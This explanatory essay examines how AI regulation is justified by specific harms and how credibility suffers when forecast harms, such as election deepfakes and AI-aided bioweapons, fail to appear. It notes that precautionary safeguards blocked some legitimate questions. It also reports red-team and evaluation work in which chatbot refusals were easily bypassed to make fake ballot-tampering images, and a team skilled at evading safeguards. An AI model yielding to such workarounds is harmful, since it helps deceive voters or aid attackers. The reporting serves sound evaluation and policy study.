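# When the harms used to justify AI regulation do not appear: effects on credibility and on later warnings

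## Why AI rules are justified by specific harms, and how such a justification can fail

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws and official requirements for the companies that build AI systems and the people who use them. Legislators took up the subject seriously after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Supporters of a rule usually justify it by naming a specific, observable harm that it should prevent, such as a faked recording of a candidate that changes a vote or a chatbot that helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. Sometimes the harm does not appear by the time stated or implied in the warning. The people who gave the warning can then lose some credibility with their audience, and support for the rule can weaken.

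Many people who warn about concrete harms from AI worry at least as much about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for AGI, and researchers disagree about when it will arrive. Those who take the prospect seriously fear that people could lose control of such systems, with human extinction as the worst case. Yet arguments for a bill tend to cite much smaller harms, such as a faked recording.

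### Why advocates argue from the nearer harm

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sorted AI risks by time when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he described problems with privacy, bias and misinformation as already present. Within two to three years, he expected systems to be good enough at science for people to misuse them, above all in biology. He placed threats to humanity as a whole from autonomous systems last, and thought their "abstract and distant nature" made them hard for policymakers to handle. He openly proposed to approach these threats indirectly, through more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them". He described the biological danger as extremely grave in itself, but he also expected rules against it to help policymakers prepare for the later threats.

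AI rules are justified by specific harms partly because people respond to harms they can picture. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were modestly compelling, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives, but the survey did not test these explanations. It also only ranked messages against one another, so it cannot show whether any message led people to act, for example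 by writing to a legislator. The researchers are also advocates, who recommend using everyday concerns to build demand for broader AI policy.

Some critics also argue for focusing on present harms because talk of extinction draws attention away from them. The evidence for this argument is weaker. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which existential-risk narratives raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms. But the experiment tested individual readers, and legislatures and funders, which have limited time and money, may behave differently.

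Concrete harms are also easier to write into law. California's SB 53, a 2025 act on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (text reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The drafters thus relied on crimes that voters already recognise, and on deaths and dollar losses that officials can count. Even loss of control, the fear closest to AGI, meets the definition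 only if it could contribute to harm on that scale.

A rule justified by a specific harm can also win support from people who doubt AGI. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* calls AGI "an ill-defined concept" and reports a poll in which most AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce it. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus of governance. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first society-wide dangers may come from systems that are superhuman in one hazardous field and mediocre in the rest. Someone who holds that view and someone who expects AGI within a few years can both vote for a rule on biological misuse without agreeing about AGI.

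Some people who fear AGI dislike this coalition. A forum essay, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, objects that rules aimed at weapons advice or at chatbots that users can trick would not stop companies from training more advanced systems. On this view, justifying a rule by a specific harm can fail even when companies fix that harm, because the rule then does nothing more and legislators have no reason to go further.

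### What AI has to add: uplift and marginal risk

The more familiar drawback of arguing from concrete harms is that other people can check them. For most harms, this means comparing AI with the tools that criminals, propagandists and terrorists already had. *Uplift* is how much better people do a harmful task with AI than with existing tools. If 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 20 in 100 complete it when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is a factor of two. *Marginal risk* is a broader term for the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing tools allow.

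The idea of marginal risk entered the AI debate largely through an argument about open models, which anyone can download and modify. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued that the critical question was how much risk these models added relative to closed models or older technology, and that evidence of this marginal risk was still quite limited. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) then reviewed several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk, though they did not conclude that it was zero. They argued that much of the disagreement arose because earlier studies had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

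Advocates of regulation also accept the comparison. Amodei's testimony focused on steps in making a weapon that a person cannot learn from Google or textbooks. About a year later, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* conceded that the uplift from its best models over existing software and internet tools was "still relatively small", though growing rapidly. SB 53 in effect writes a marginal-risk test into law by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

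Risk does not necessarily rise in proportion to uplift, the improvement AI makes to people's skills. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would become about twice as likely. The gap is plausible because an attacker also needs a motive and materials, and must avoid the police. A warning about a concrete harm can therefore fail because the harm never occurs, because it occurs just as often without AI, or because AI makes people better at a task that was not the real obstacle.

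### Four forms of warning

How a warning can fail depends on what the speaker committed to. A single speech often mixes the forms of warning below, which causes much of the later argument.

A *dated prediction* names a harm and a time. For example, "within two years, someone will use AI in a biological attack" fails if two years pass without one. Amodei's testimony is often remembered as a prediction of this kind, but his wording was more careful. He saw a "substantial risk" that in two to three years AI systems could fill in all the missing steps, if companies and governments did not put suitable safeguards in place. His claim was about what AI systems could do, not whether an attack would happen. At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal left out these qualifications when he told the witnesses that a number of them had "put the timeline at two years" for some of the gravest biological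 dangers (The Washington Times, 2023). Amodei's window ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and a fair test of his claim has to measure what models without safeguards could do by then. The absence of an attack shows little about whether he was right, partly because developers did add safeguards.

A rule can be justified by a *stated probability* of harm. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% at the lower rate and about 86% (0.985^10) at the higher one. One year without an epidemic therefore cannot refute either estimate, and ten years would barely help distinguish them.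 Such a forecast fails when the same forecasters' estimates across many questions do not match how often the events happen, or when evidence about an intermediate step, such as the results of a laboratory trial, goes against them.

A *"could happen" claim* asserts only that a harm is possible. California's legislators made one in the findings of SB 53, recording a "concern" that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". The passage of time never refutes such a claim; someone has to show that the mechanism does not work or that AI adds nothing to it. But a bare possibility gives legislators no idea how much money or inconvenience preventing the harm is worth.

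A *precautionary trigger* is a safeguard that someone adopts because they cannot rule out a danger. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections against the model helping with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* stated that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The company reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if later tests put the model safely below the danger threshold. The trigger would then have proved unnecessary, but nobody would have made a false prediction. The safeguard would still have had drawbacks in the meantime, including blocking some legitimate questions.

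### A proposed rule is not a prediction

A rule can be justified even if the harm it guards against is unlikely, though critics of AI regulation often treat a call for a rule as a forecast of disaster without it. A city can require fire exits without predicting that any given building will burn. Roughly, a rule is worth having if (p − q) × H > C, where p is the chance of the harm without the rule, q the chance with it, H the size of the harm and C the cost of the rule. This can hold even when p is below one half. Given the expert forecast above, a rule that brought the yearly risk from 1.5% back down to 0.3% would save 1,200 lives a year on average, but in more than 98 years out of 100 nothing would happen with or without the rule.

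The best-known appeals of 2023 gave no date for a catastrophe, so it is a mistake to count them as failed predictions. These were the March open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many AI executives signed in May. But if advocates justified a rule by claiming that a harm was close, evidence that the harm was much less likely to occur soon than they thought counts against the rule.

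### Credibility and legitimacy

*Credibility* is how much an audience believes a speaker's next claim. *Legitimacy* is how much people accept a rule as justified, regardless of who argued for it. A warning that doesn't come true directly damages the speaker's credibility, but it damages the rule's legitimacy only to the extent that the rule depended on that warning.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California accepted the warning of catastrophic harm from AI but not the legitimacy of the rule based on it when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against such harm and would have set up a state board to oversee them. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he argued that the bill selected models by their cost and computing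 power instead of the risk they posed, and might give the public a false sense of security. A California framework, he wrote, "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. A year later, SB 53 became law with narrower duties, mostly publication and incident reporting.

Conversely, a person may disbelieve every forecast AI companies make and still accept a ban on using AI to defraud pensioners, because the harm is obvious and the ban does not depend on any forecast.

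### From one warning to the next

Typically, advocates give a warning, and legislators either write a rule based on it or decline to. Researchers or events then test the warning. The public reacts to the result, usually to a shortened version of it, much as Blumenthal reduced Amodei's statement to a two-year timeline. Politicians, companies and litigants use the result to argue for or against the rule. The next warning may come from different people and concern a far more capable system, but its audience remembers the last one.

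In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists famine, overpopulation and peak oil as catastrophes that never came, and adds AI as one more panic. This is an example of *spillover*, a loss of belief in one warning because a different warning did not come true. Lewis is a single commentator, so his essay does not show how many people reason as he does.

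Evidence of a risk can also come before a proposed rule and support the people who warned about it. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed federal rules on four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research (Anthropic, 2026). To show that such risks were not hypothetical, the company pointed to its own model Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

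## Election deepfakes: a warning tested by elections, 2024 to 2026

Elections are good tests of a warning because everyone knows the date by which the harm should have appeared. The warning here was about *deepfakes*, which are realistic images, recordings or videos, made with AI, of people doing or saying things they never did. More than 60 countries, with over half of the world's population, held elections in 2024. In an analysis for the Munich Security Conference (2024), Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler concluded that through September propagandists had used AI less, and to less effect, than most observers had expected. The US midterms of November 2026, in which campaigns used much more AI, were a second test.

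### What people expected of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and added that AI was amplifying false information that could destabilise societies. This ranking covered all false information, not only deepfakes and other AI-generated content. The Forum also ranked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation second among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. It did not specify what would count as a crisis in either ranking, so no election result could strictly refute them. Věra Jourová, then a vice president of the European Commission, was blunter, likening AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb".

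In January 2024 the warning briefly seemed to be coming true. Up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a voice like President Joe Biden's urged them not to vote in the state's Democratic primary. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording, which the magician said took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2024). Within days the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone networks, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. It fined the consultant $6 million, though rules against deceptive robocalls had existed for years before voices could be cloned so cheaply.

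Sixteen states passed laws on the use of AI in elections and campaigns, many of which required a label on AI-made media published close to an election. Opponents have since challenged several of the laws in court. The experts who supported such measures mostly claimed only that deepfakes could mislead voters, discourage them from voting or help foreign adversaries. Journalists and officials who spoke of an "AI election year" turned these claims into something closer to a prediction about a particular year, and by the end of 2024 people were judging that prediction rather than the original claims.

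### Counting the fakes

The best-known check of this warning is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. They sorted all 78 uses of AI that WIRED had recorded in elections around the world in 2024 by apparent intent. They classed a fake clip of a candidate saying something he had not said as deceptive, but not a parody, a chatbot's mistaken answer to an honest question, or a candidate's open use of AI to translate a speech. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive voters about politics.

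For each deceptive case, the two then estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, by hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars, and one video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. This is a test of marginal risk, and by their estimates AI added very little.

The cost estimate is convincing for something like the Biden robocall, where the sender needed only one recording and the harder job was getting it to voters. It is less convincing for a campaign that needs many different recordings, since a thousand would cost $300,000 at $300 each, against $1,000 at the magician's price. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that distribution is the bottleneck in any influence operation, and AI does not make distribution cheaper. Their reply fits 2024, at least. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University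 and helps run a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that he had seen no large last-minute campaign to mislead Americans about where to vote.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted in earlier essays that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were evaluating their own forecast. They used their judgement to classify each use as deceptive or not, and the distinction is sometimes fine. They first wrote that most of the uses were not deceptive and later corrected this to half.

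Other researchers used different methods and reached similar totals. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only AI-made items that went viral and found 27 across the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. The German Marshall Fund listed 133 election deepfakes worldwide from September 2023 onward. The News Literacy Project, a US charity that teaches people to judge news, collected nearly 1,000 false claims about the 2024 US election and found AI in about 6% of them. It found *cheap fakes*, genuine material misleadingly edited or captioned without AI, seven times as often as AI-made content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to 1. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers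 had rated. The company had an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers choose what to check.

These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed and recognised as AI, so they miss convincing fakes that nobody exposed and voice messages that circulated only in private chat groups. They can also include items that were not made with AI, as the hired actor in WIRED's database shows. And they give a clip that ten million people watched the same weight as one that a few hundred watched.

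A count of fakes does not measure how many votes they changed. Carr and Köhler compared election results with the polls and saw no clear sign that AI had swung any election, but this comparison could reveal only a large effect. If the New Hampshire call had kept one in fifty of its 25,000 recipients at home, the 500 lost votes would be 0.05 percentage points in an electorate of a million, and polls routinely miss by several points. The hardest case to judge is Slovakia's election in autumn 2023. Days before the vote, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss rigging it. The party then lost unexpectedly, and nobody has been able to say how much the recording contributed.

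The evidence from 2024 rules out the flood of deepfakes that people had forecast and makes it unlikely that deepfakes decided any large national election. It does not rule out that a deepfake changed the result of a close local race.

### Why 2024 was quiet

People who accept that little happened disagree about the reason, and the reason matters for what to expect next.

One explanation is that propagandists did not need AI. Donald Trump repeatedly claimed in speeches and interviews, without any synthetic media, that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote. More than half of Americans told pollsters in October 2024 that they worried about noncitizens voting. Russian operatives staged a video in which an actress falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. US intelligence officials judged in September 2024 that AI had not "revolutionized" foreign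 influence operations. Kapoor and Narayanan generalise from such cases that people seek out and share false stories that fit what they already believe, and that even a very good fake convinces few others. AI increases the supply of false stories, but the new material competes for the attention of the same partisans. They add that this theory may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties can already reach most voters. Cheap AI content might matter more in a country where one party has far more money or control of the media.

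The rival explanation is that the warning worked. This would be an example of the *preparedness paradox*, in which a warning leads people to avert a harm and then looks mistaken because the harm didn't happen. Schiff believes that the attention of advocates, officials and researchers made a difference in 2024. OpenAI's systems rejected about 250,000 requests to generate images of candidates, and large technology companies had signed an accord in February 2024 to combat deceptive AI content in elections. But Tuquero reported that PolitiFact had easily got Meta's AI to produce images that could support the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio. In *The Apocalypse That Wasn’t* (2024), published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier judged that OpenAI's ban on political uses was ineffective and that such use was widespread.

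A third possibility is that campaigns held back because their staff and consultants believed voters would punish a candidate who made deepfakes. In Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argued that this restraint was the main thing preventing harmful use in 2024. He thought the belief was crumbling by late 2025, and cited AI videos mocking protesters and political opponents that the White House and Trump had posted.

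On Harper's account, campaigns would use much more AI in 2026. If he was also right that restraint had prevented the harm, this increase should cause it. If Kapoor and Narayanan were right about demand, AI would not move many votes however much campaigns used it.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used much more AI in their ads for the 2026 midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan group at Wesleyan University that has tracked political advertising since 2010, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the whole 2024 cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Its estimate for the midterms reached at least $187 million, NPR reported in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The estimate rose through the year as follows.

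| Date of Wesleyan's estimate | AI ads identified | Spending on them | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | not given |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 83% |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 88% |
| After the election | not given | at least $187 million | over 90% |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the last percentage as a share of the ads, not of the money. NPR's version is probably right, since Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending in October.

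The Wesleyan Media Project explained its method in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Its researchers followed news reports of AI ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and checked any ads that student coders flagged as looking synthetic. They took spending estimates from AdImpact, which tracks what campaigns pay to air each ad. The researchers regard their total as an undercount. No federal rule requires campaigns to label AI in ads, and in September 69% of the identified ads had no disclaimer. Co-director Michael Franz conceded in May that his team catches the obvious deepfakes and misses less obvious uses.

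But the $187 million includes the full cost of airing any ad made even partly with AI, so it doesn't measure how much campaigns spent on deceiving people. Some ads used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. In Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Wesleyan's researchers described a range from small visual improvements to lifelike fakes of Barack Obama, Nancy Pelosi and others. One fake showed a Republican Senate candidate from Louisiana driving a school bus full of undocumented immigrants. The rise since 2024 is certain, but the exact ratio, over 3,000 to 1, is unreliable because both totals are undercounts.

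A fair number of the ads did show people saying things they had never said. In Texas, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee showed the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, reading out his old tweets and adding comments he never made. A political action committee (PAC) attacked Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, with a scene in which he laughed at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". That ad carried an AI disclaimer, but an ad against Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia that placed him in a beauty salon did not. Talarico began ending his own ads with a line saying that humans had made them.

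Lower costs explain part of the change. Fred Davis, who makes campaign ads, told The New York Times that a scene which once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. That saving is far larger than the few hundred dollars Kapoor and Narayanan estimated AI saves a deceiver. Their estimate was probably right for the crude images and audio clips they were pricing, but by 2026 campaigns were making polished video for television, where AI saved them a lot of money.

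### Whether the ads moved anyone

Many of the Republicans whom these ads supported lost. Ken Paxton, whose campaign and supporters made several deepfake ads about Talarico, lost the Texas Senate race to him. Bruce Blakeman lost the governor's race in New York after releasing an AI ad in which Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, promoted a "political delusion pill". Strategists from both parties told NPR that the ads had not made a memorable difference. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought many were too absurd to work and that real people telling true stories are more persuasive. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, could not recall a memorable one.

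This is the opinion of people who make ads for a living, given soon after the vote. The list of losing candidates does not measure the ads' effect. A candidate who lost by four points might have lost by five without the ads, and sponsors may have spent most in races that were already difficult. Paxton won the Republican primary, during which an ad supporting him showed his opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. His defeat in November is no better evidence that AI ads fail than his primary win is that they work.

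To measure the effect, a researcher would need to show an ad in randomly chosen areas, or to randomly chosen viewers, and compare their votes with those of people who had not seen it. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the midterm ads by mid-November 2026. The ads may sometimes hurt the side that uses them. *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (FiftyPlusOne, 2026) refers to growing evidence of a backlash, and *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Republican consultants had worried about one in the spring. The most effective uses of AI may also not have been ads. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025) recalls that Trump's 2016 campaign seemed to neglect digital methods, and outsiders learned only afterwards how heavily it had relied on them.

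With those limits, the 2026 midterms are evidence against the idea that restraint by campaigns kept deepfakes from deciding elections in 2024. Campaigns on at least one side largely abandoned that restraint, and no result has been traced to a deepfake. The midterms are weaker evidence against the original fear, which was about covert deception, because they tested whether open, partisan AI ads move voters much. A television ad that names its sponsor and is full of politicians in Greek armour is a caricature, and most viewers take it as one. There are still very few examples to study of an anonymous account releasing a fake recording two days before the vote, too late for anyone to disprove it.

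### Distrust and better fakes

Those who gave the original warnings, and some who doubted them, have pointed to harms that a tally of results would miss.

The most common concern is general distrust. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford Law School says he thinks Americans are losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. Travis Ridout, another of Wesleyan's directors, worried that candidates would spend their time answering fabrications instead of explaining their own plans. According to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026), he also pointed out that a voter can recognise a video as AI and still absorb its false claim. This is a serious problem for strategists who are reassured that voters can spot AI, since people also remember the message of a cartoon without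 mistaking it for a photograph.

Distrust also helps people who want to deny something real, an advantage researchers call the *liar's dividend*. In August 2024 Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. An Indian politician dismissed a clip of himself criticising his own party as a deepfake, but independent fact-checkers found it authentic. For such denials to work, the public only needs to have heard that convincing fakes exist, so the warnings may themselves contribute to the liar's dividend. It is less clear how often the denials succeed. In these three cases journalists or fact-checkers contradicted the claim, though some supporters may have believed it anyway.

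Distrust is a much harder harm to test than a changed result, because Americans' trust in institutions was falling long before generative AI and separating AI's share would take careful work. A UC San Diego survey found 61% of Americans concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the 2026 election, including 66% of Republicans, whose own side had made most of the AI ads. The survey measured worry about the harm, which is not evidence that the harm took place, although if many people doubt that an election was fair, that is damaging in itself.

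Another reply is that fakes will improve. Steinhauser expects that by 2028 viewers will not be able to tell AI ads from any others. He is probably right about the technology, and it may happen sooner. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that works on voting rights, described a study of six popular chatbots. Between February and August 2026, he and his colleagues gave them false claims about elections, taken from the social media feeds of people who deny election results. All six consistently declined to endorse the claims, though they made some factual errors.

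The results were much worse with images, audio and video. Every tool the team tested produced convincing false content, including a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked the chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most got it wrong, even with images they had generated. Some refusals were easy to get around. The video and image tool Runway drew a scene of mail tampering with ordinary letters instead of ballots, and Google's Gemini replaced the letters with ballots on request. When the team repeated its image tests in October, ChatGPT had improved and answered such requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta's AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

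These tests are good evidence that the safeguards of 2026 can prevent little, and they weaken the claim that developers' precautions keep elections safe. They do not show how many people used the tools in this way, or whether any voter believed the results. Kapoor and Narayanan list earlier occasions when a new tool revived the same fear: OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019, the 2020 US election and Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. Concern about retouched photographs led to a bill in Congress in 1912. Someone who thinks demand is the real limit will expect 2028 to resemble 2024 however good the fakes are, while someone who thinks the technology was not ready will expect a change. The fakes have improved a good deal since 2024 without a visible effect on results, which favours the first view, but two or three election cycles are too few to rely on.

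### Persuasion without fakes

The strongest new evidence that AI could affect votes is about persuasion and has little to do with deepfakes. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 preprint by a team from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people in experiments often report a change of opinion without giving anything up.

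This result is still far from showing that chatbots can change an election. A donation is a decision on the spot, while a vote may come weeks later, after the other side has replied. People who sign up for an experiment also pay attention to the argument, whereas a campaign has to win the attention of voters who are busy or hostile. The distribution problem that Kapoor and Narayanan raised about fake images therefore applies to chatbots too, though it may be less severe because people increasingly take their questions to chatbots without anyone having to advertise. Carr and Köhler foresaw something like this in 2024. They thought that chatbots lacked their audience's trust and the ability to tailor a message, and that the danger would grow as people formed relationships with AI companions.

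A few contests suggest that openly using AI to talk with voters already helps candidates. Jason Palmer, a little-known candidate, beat Biden in the 2024 Democratic contest in American Samoa, and Schneier attributes the win at least partly to Palmer's use of AI-generated emails, texts, audio and video. In Tokyo, the independent Takahiro Anno had an AI avatar answer 8,600 questions from voters and finished fifth of 56 candidates for governor. Neither man was trying to deceive anyone. American Samoa is tiny, and Anno may have gained as much from the novelty and press coverage as from the answers. Still, AI more plausibly won votes in these two contests than in any of the listed deepfake cases.

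Covert operations have changed too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The operatives relied on ordinary written articles and on editors who believed the reporters were real. The outlets already had readers, which solved part of the distribution problem. How many of those readers changed their minds is unknown.

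### The harm or the route

The 2024 warning was that AI would distort how people vote by deceiving large numbers of them with realistic fakes. The evidence counts heavily against this kind of mass deception, at least for large elections in countries where most voters have already picked a side. Fakes were rare among the falsehoods of 2024 and easy to replace with older methods, and they were plentiful in 2026 without any clear effect. The evidence on whether AI distorts voting by any means is thinner and more mixed. The persuasion experiments give some reason to take that possibility more seriously than in 2024, but nobody has yet shown it happening at the scale of an election.

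Advocates can fairly say that they were right to worry about AI and elections but wrong about the mechanism. But if they move from fake recordings to distrust, and from distrust to persuasive chatbots, each time the previous claim is tested, no election could ever refute their warning. Critics are entitled to ask in advance what would count as failure. The fear about persuasion, at least, would prove mistaken if campaigns ran chatbots that talked to voters at scale and randomised comparisons found that these moved no more votes than a phone call from a volunteer.

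By November 2026 about 30 states had legislation on deepfakes in campaign ads, some of it requiring labels. A label tells viewers that a video is synthetic, but it does little about a chatbot that openly presents itself as AI and persuades people with accurate facts. No legislature had such chatbots in mind when it was writing about faked voices. If persuasion is the real danger, most of the rules that the 2024 warning produced address a different problem.

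Rules against election deepfakes may be worth keeping even if deepfakes don't swing elections, because they protect people from impersonation. In polling that Wesleyan's researchers cite, 78% of registered voters favoured a ban on AI content that makes deceptive claims about candidates. Talarico objected to hearing himself say things he had never said, and he would have had the same complaint if the ads had cost him no votes. Legislators who defended the rules mainly as protection against impersonation would have had less to explain after 2024.

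## Bioweapons: a warning tested by experiments

In July 2023 Amodei warned US senators that AI could soon enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Unlike a warning about an election, this one has no date by which it can be checked, and large biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would prove little. Researchers have therefore tested it with experiments that compare people doing part of the work with AI to people doing it with only the internet. Two studies published in early 2024 found no clear difference. A much better laboratory trial, published in February 2026, also found none on its main measure, but a computer-based study published the same month found a large difference.

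### What Amodei claimed

Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast rested on six months of work by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. They found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the steps that an attacker cannot easily look up, but "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated that later models, without suitable safeguards, could fill in all of them. He wrote that this could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large attack.

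He was therefore making two claims, one about what models would know and one about what people could do with that knowledge. He gave the public only a coarse summary of Anthropic's findings and offered senators private briefings. Secrecy makes sense for this subject, but it left outsiders unable to check the findings he was extrapolating from.

Many listeners never heard the condition about safeguards. In the passage of Amodei's spoken testimony that appears in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he mentions the two to three years and the substantial risk, but not the safeguards. Testing the written version requires models with their safeguards removed, but models as the public gets them would be a fair test of the spoken version. Later experiments used both kinds, which makes their results harder to compare.

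### Two early studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first public comparisons, a *red-team* exercise in which researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, played attackers. Twelve three-person teams each planned a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored how workable each plan was, from 1 to 9.

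Plans made with AI scored 3.30 on average, and plans made without it scored 3.52. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the level the experts called satisfactory.

With only four teams working without AI, the exercise could have detected only a very large effect. Those four teams' scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, so who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had AI. The results of three extra teams support this. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and they came last and third from last of all 15 teams despite having a model. The other extra team was skilled at getting around models' safeguards and scored highest. But its biology score came mainly from its members' careful reading of academic papers, and its plan did not go through the full review, which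 lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

The models also refused many questions, and several teams went back to Google. This makes the exercise a poor test of Amodei's written claim, which was about AI without safeguards. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time, but noted that they had not measured how far beyond. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected to a broader conclusion that accompanied the report, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. The teams had only written plans, and nobody had tested whether AI helps people carry them out.

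In the same month, OpenAI published its own study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written tasks covering different stages of making a biological threat, and graders who did not know who had used AI scored the answers out of 10.

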